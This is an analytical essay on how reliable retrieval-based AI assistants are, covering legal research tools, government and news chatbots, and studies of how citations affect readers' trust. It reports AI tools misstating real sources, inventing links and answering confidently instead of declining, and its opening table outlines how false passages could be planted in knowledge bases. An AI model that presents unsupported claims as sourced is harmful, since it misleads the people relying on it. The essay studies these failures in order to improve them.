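| Main obstacle for an attacker | Getting access | Other editors | Getting the search to return the page |
| Likely route | An insider, a stolen account or a corrupted supplier | A false edit that lasts until someone copies it | A claim on a subject that reliable sites ignore |
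| Who can correct it | Staff | Almost anyone | Only the owner of each site |

No experiment has tested the same attack on all three, but a closed base should be the hardest to tamper with because outsiders can't write to it. That advantage ends once a false passage gets in. A small collection may have no second passage to contradict the planted one, and its operator has probably told the model to trust the collection. Fewer outsiders can see the entries, so a false one may also last longer.

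Many closed bases also contain material copied from open ones such as Wikipedia, along with any vandalism that was in the copy.

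## Deployed systems and the people who rely on them

A commercial assistant combines a model with a knowledge base, a search engine and a set of instructions, and the company that sells it usually keeps the details secret. Auditors therefore test these products as customers would, by typing in questions. They check the answers against outside evidence, so an answer copied from a wrong entry counts as wrong. These audits reflect what users read better than laboratory experiments do, but they are less useful for finding what causes the errors.

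### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Their databases contain court decisions and statutes, with flags that warn lawyers when a decision has been overruled. In late 2023 both companies began selling AI assistants that answer from these databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

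Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not later pick ones that suited a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overruled an earlier case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

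The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage would be a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A second reviewer graded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

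| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did from memory. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

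Practical Law searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often lacked the material to answer a question. It gave fewer than half as many accurate answers as the Westlaw tool, but also only about half as many hallucinations. If a right answer earns one point, Practical Law scores higher than Westlaw when the penalty for an error is more than about 1.4 points. Lexis+ AI scores higher than both whatever the penalty.

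Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, which gave Westlaw more room for mistakes. Length probably doesn't explain all of the difference in their error rates. If mistakes were spread evenly through the text, about 22% of Westlaw's answers would still contain a mistake after being cut to 219 words.

Most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues published are misreadings of real documents. The Westlaw tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that struck it down. When someone asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided.

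This kind of mistake is easy to make with court decisions because they describe arguments the court rejects and rules it overturns. A model can copy a sentence accurately from a real decision and still misstate the law. In the earlier formula for adding up errors, these cases count as correct entries that the model misuses, so checking the entries more carefully would not prevent them.

Editorial flags may even have made some mistakes harder to find. The Westlaw tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out flagged cases. If so, the false sentence stayed in the answer without the citation that would have been the reader's best clue to the error.

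### The vendors' objections and newer tests

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Practical Law because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quotes the company's objection that Practical Law was not intended for legal research in primary sources. This was a fair criticism of the comparison with Lexis+ AI, although Thomson Reuters had marketed Practical Law for research across all major areas of law. The company then granted access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as Practical Law.

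Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The Stanford study's figure was 42%, and counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise it only to 67%, so a stricter definition of a complete answer can't fully explain the gap. Trick questions don't explain it either, since the products did best on questions with false assumptions. Customers may still ask easier questions than the researchers did.

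LexisNexis told the journalist Steven Lerner that its internal research had also found a lower hallucination rate. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cites a complaint that the vendors disputed the method without publishing their own data. It also notes that both companies have released newer products, so the 2024 figures should not be applied to the tools lawyers use now.

In a newer test, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 US legal questions to three specialised products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Its *VLAIR* legal research report, published in October 2025, concluded that specialised and general AI could both be highly accurate, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The specialised products did better at supporting their answers with authoritative sources. Alexi, which makes one of them,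 announced that its product had been accurate on 80% of the questions, compared with 71% for the lawyers.

This suggests that a legal collection now improves an answer's sources more than its accuracy. However, the market leaders are missing from the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors have more reason to withhold poor results than good ones, so the published scores may make the industry look better than it is.

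Misreadings of real cases have also reached the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer prepared appeal briefs with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product, and left the checking to his staff. In April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the court removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on the appeal. Such mistakes are harder to catch than invented cases, but one ruling doesn't show how often CoCounsel makes them.

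### Clinical references and government guidance

These legal results may not apply to medical assistants, including those that answer from clinical references edited by doctors. Clinical articles are meant to give current advice, so they should contain fewer statements that their authors reject than court decisions do. But a doctor may have only minutes to act on an answer, and retrieval did not make GPT-4o's medical answers more accurate in the laboratory test by Kim and colleagues. Auditors of a medical product could borrow the legal study's design. They would register questions in advance, including some about withdrawn drugs and replaced guidelines, and have doctors open every cited source.

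GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers questions about taxes, benefits and visas from official guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The developers measured accuracy, safety and trust, and felt confident enough to start offering the assistant to everyone who uses the government's app. Unlike the legal audits, the pilots used real users' questions, but the developers were judging their own product.

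### News from the open web

In early 2025, the Tow Center tested eight AI tools that search the open web. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that led an ordinary Google search to the original article within the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools were generally bad at declining to answer when they couldn't do so accurately. They also invented links, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

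Later in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and country tested. The study found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers, and the full report by the EBU and BBC covers sourcing, missing context and the confusion of opinion with fact as well as factual errors. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) treats that figure as an error rate, but many of those answers may have had their facts right. Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of missing or poor sources, according to TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?*.

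Newer assistants can be very accurate on narrow questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always took the right answer from it. In 39% of the errors, they found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% they answered from a different source on the same subject.

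The chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five regional services. They could read Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages. One chatbot was asked for Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi article put at 7%. It found an English industry website that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. The user would have had little or no indication that the answer came from a different kind of source.

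False assumptions in the questions reduced accuracy more. On four days, the researchers changed one detail in each question about the United States and Canada, such as who had made a statement. The four chatbots tested this way had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false assumptions but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

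Audits of whole answers produce much higher error rates. Forum AI, an evaluation company, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the highest average score for the quality of its sources, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 25% of Gemini's. Many of the errors were in precise details, such as a share price that was a few dollars off, and readers would be unlikely to catch them.

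The two audits are less contradictory than they seem, because a multiple-choice question tests only one claim, while a written answer can make many. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of such answers will contain an error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If those answers were also the most detailed, they had more claims to get wrong, which may help explain the finding.

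### Answers that change from day to day

Most auditors ask each question once, so they can't detect a chatbot that is right on some days and wrong on others. Researchers at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ask leading chatbots the same questions every day. The charity scores the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

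Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this benchmark, appeared in October 2026 after ten weeks of testing. Fact-checkers marked repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, missed policy changes, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

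A chatbot that is right six days out of seven will probably pass a one-day test, but someone who asks on the seventh day gets a wrong answer with no sign that it is unusual. The answer could change because the search returns different pages, the company has updated the model, or text generation is partly random. A fixed collection would remove the first cause. It would not correct an outdated entry, which can lead the chatbot to give the same wrong answer every day and so appear consistent.

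The sample of 22 questions is too small to establish a general error rate, and chatbots do worse on harder questions. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published articles correcting it. Publishing a correction online is therefore not enough, because the chatbot still has to find it and rely on it.

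Outdated answers can also cost users money. The consumer organisation Which? scored AI assistants between 58% and 67% for accuracy on personal finance questions. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a pensions service that no longer exists.

### Why these audits can't isolate curation

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the legal questions, while 41% of Claude's answers about the news contained a false claim. These rates don't show that LexisNexis's editors made the difference, because the questions, the models and the definitions of an error all differed.

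Comparisons within one audit have similar problems. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool both search broad, professionally edited collections of US law, yet one hallucinated about twice as often as the other. Most of that difference probably comes from the model, the search software, the instructions and the length of the answers. In the news audit, legal restrictions also affected the results. The BBC blocks many AI companies from copying its articles, which puts chatbots that comply with the block at a disadvantage on questions drawn from BBC stories. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude cited it in none.

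The comparison between GPT-4 and the Westlaw tool comes closest to an experiment, since the tool apparently ran on GPT-4. But Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have encouraged it to guess, and nobody outside Thomson Reuters knows what instructions the Westlaw tool received. The tool's lower error rate could therefore be due to retrieval, differences in the instructions, or both.

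To isolate the effect of curation, a company would have to keep the model, the search software and the instructions the same and change only the collection. Thomson Reuters could, for instance, run its assistant on the Westlaw database with and without the editors' flags and notes. The difference in results would measure what the editors contribute. Also running it on the open web would show the combined effect of checking and coverage. Outsiders can't run these tests because they have access only to the finished product.

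### How citations affect trust

The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the reader notices the mistake. Citations should help because readers can use them to check the answer, but they can also make it look reliable to people who never check.

Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend. Some participants saw the answers with clickable references, and others saw them without. Some references were valid, and others were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

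References raised both trust and willingness to share, and invalid references raised them as much as valid ones. The text of the answers was the same, so trust rose without any gain in accuracy.

The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs. It was not significant for the other six, which included questions on vaccines and climate change. References had more influence on people without a college degree and on those who had never worked in technology.

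Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so references encouraged some checking. Perhaps too few people opened a broken link to affect the average. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time on them. This correlation doesn't prove that trust made them careless.

In everyday use, most people probably don't open the sources that a model cites. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to sources. The share of individual answers that people check could be even lower, because someone who opens a link once a week may also say yes. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer that misstates a genuine source. If 250 open the source and half of them read far enough to notice the error, 875 people are still misinformed.

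*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey results suggesting that people's trust in an AI answer also depends on the news brands it cites. Both articles appeared in Press Gazette, a trade publication for the news industry, and the industry would benefit if AI companies believed this. The finding is still plausible, and it makes Claude's results in the Forum AI test more worrying. If respected sources make readers less suspicious, an assistant that cites them but misreports them may mislead more people than one that cites obscure websites.

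A Which? survey reported by TechRound found that 51% of UK adults use AI to search the web. Nearly half of these users trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. Frequent users may have learned which questions AI answers well, or people who already trust it may use it more.

Trusting imperfect answers doesn't necessarily leave people worse informed. The UK's AI Security Institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, even when the institute had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The study is good evidence against the fear that chatbots generally misinform voters. But it measured average beliefs on four political issues, so it would not detect the harm to one person who relied on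 an old tax rate.

### Showing doubt, dates and quotations

A better design would make people trust right answers more than wrong ones. Li and Aral tested one candidate, which highlights text in green for high confidence and orange for low confidence. Some answers had only orange highlighting, and others had both colours. Both versions lowered trust, and the orange-only version lowered it more. Since no answers had only green highlighting, the experiment can't show how people would react to an answer marked as confident throughout.

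Lower trust is not an improvement in itself. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and readers believe 90% of each. A warning that reduces this to 70% for both protects them from 4 wrong answers but makes them doubt 16 more right ones. A better-placed warning that reduces belief in wrong answers to 40%, and in right answers only to 85%, protects them from 10 wrong answers and makes them doubt 4 more right ones. The better result is possible only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which many models' confidence does poorly.

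Li and Aral also tested a general explanation of how AI search works and its limits. On average, it had no effect on trust, but it increased trust in the answers among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because the text, which came from Google, included the claim that "high quality web results" reduce hallucination.

More specific information could help readers catch the mistakes that auditors found:

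| Mistake | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Westlaw's tool credited a court with a promise to protect players' rights in a video game | The original sentence, which begins "Linden announced" and so shows that the defendant made the promise |
| Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law as being in force | A notice beside the answer that a court had struck the law down |
| Copilot quoted old tax rates | The dates between which the rates applied |
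| A lawyer's brief contained false quotations from real cases | A program that searches each case for the exact words |

These remedies are inferences from the errors, and experiments with users would have to confirm that they work. Their main advantage is that they save readers effort. A reader can compare a sentence with a quotation in seconds, while finding the relevant passage in a long court decision may take many minutes. Software should copy the quotation from the source, because a model that writes it from memory may change the words. A quotation cannot expose a false entry, because it will repeat the entry's error.

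Companies may hesitate to adopt designs that lower trust, since a rival that shows only confidently worded text and a row of links could seem more reliable. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can test such designs on real users, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results.
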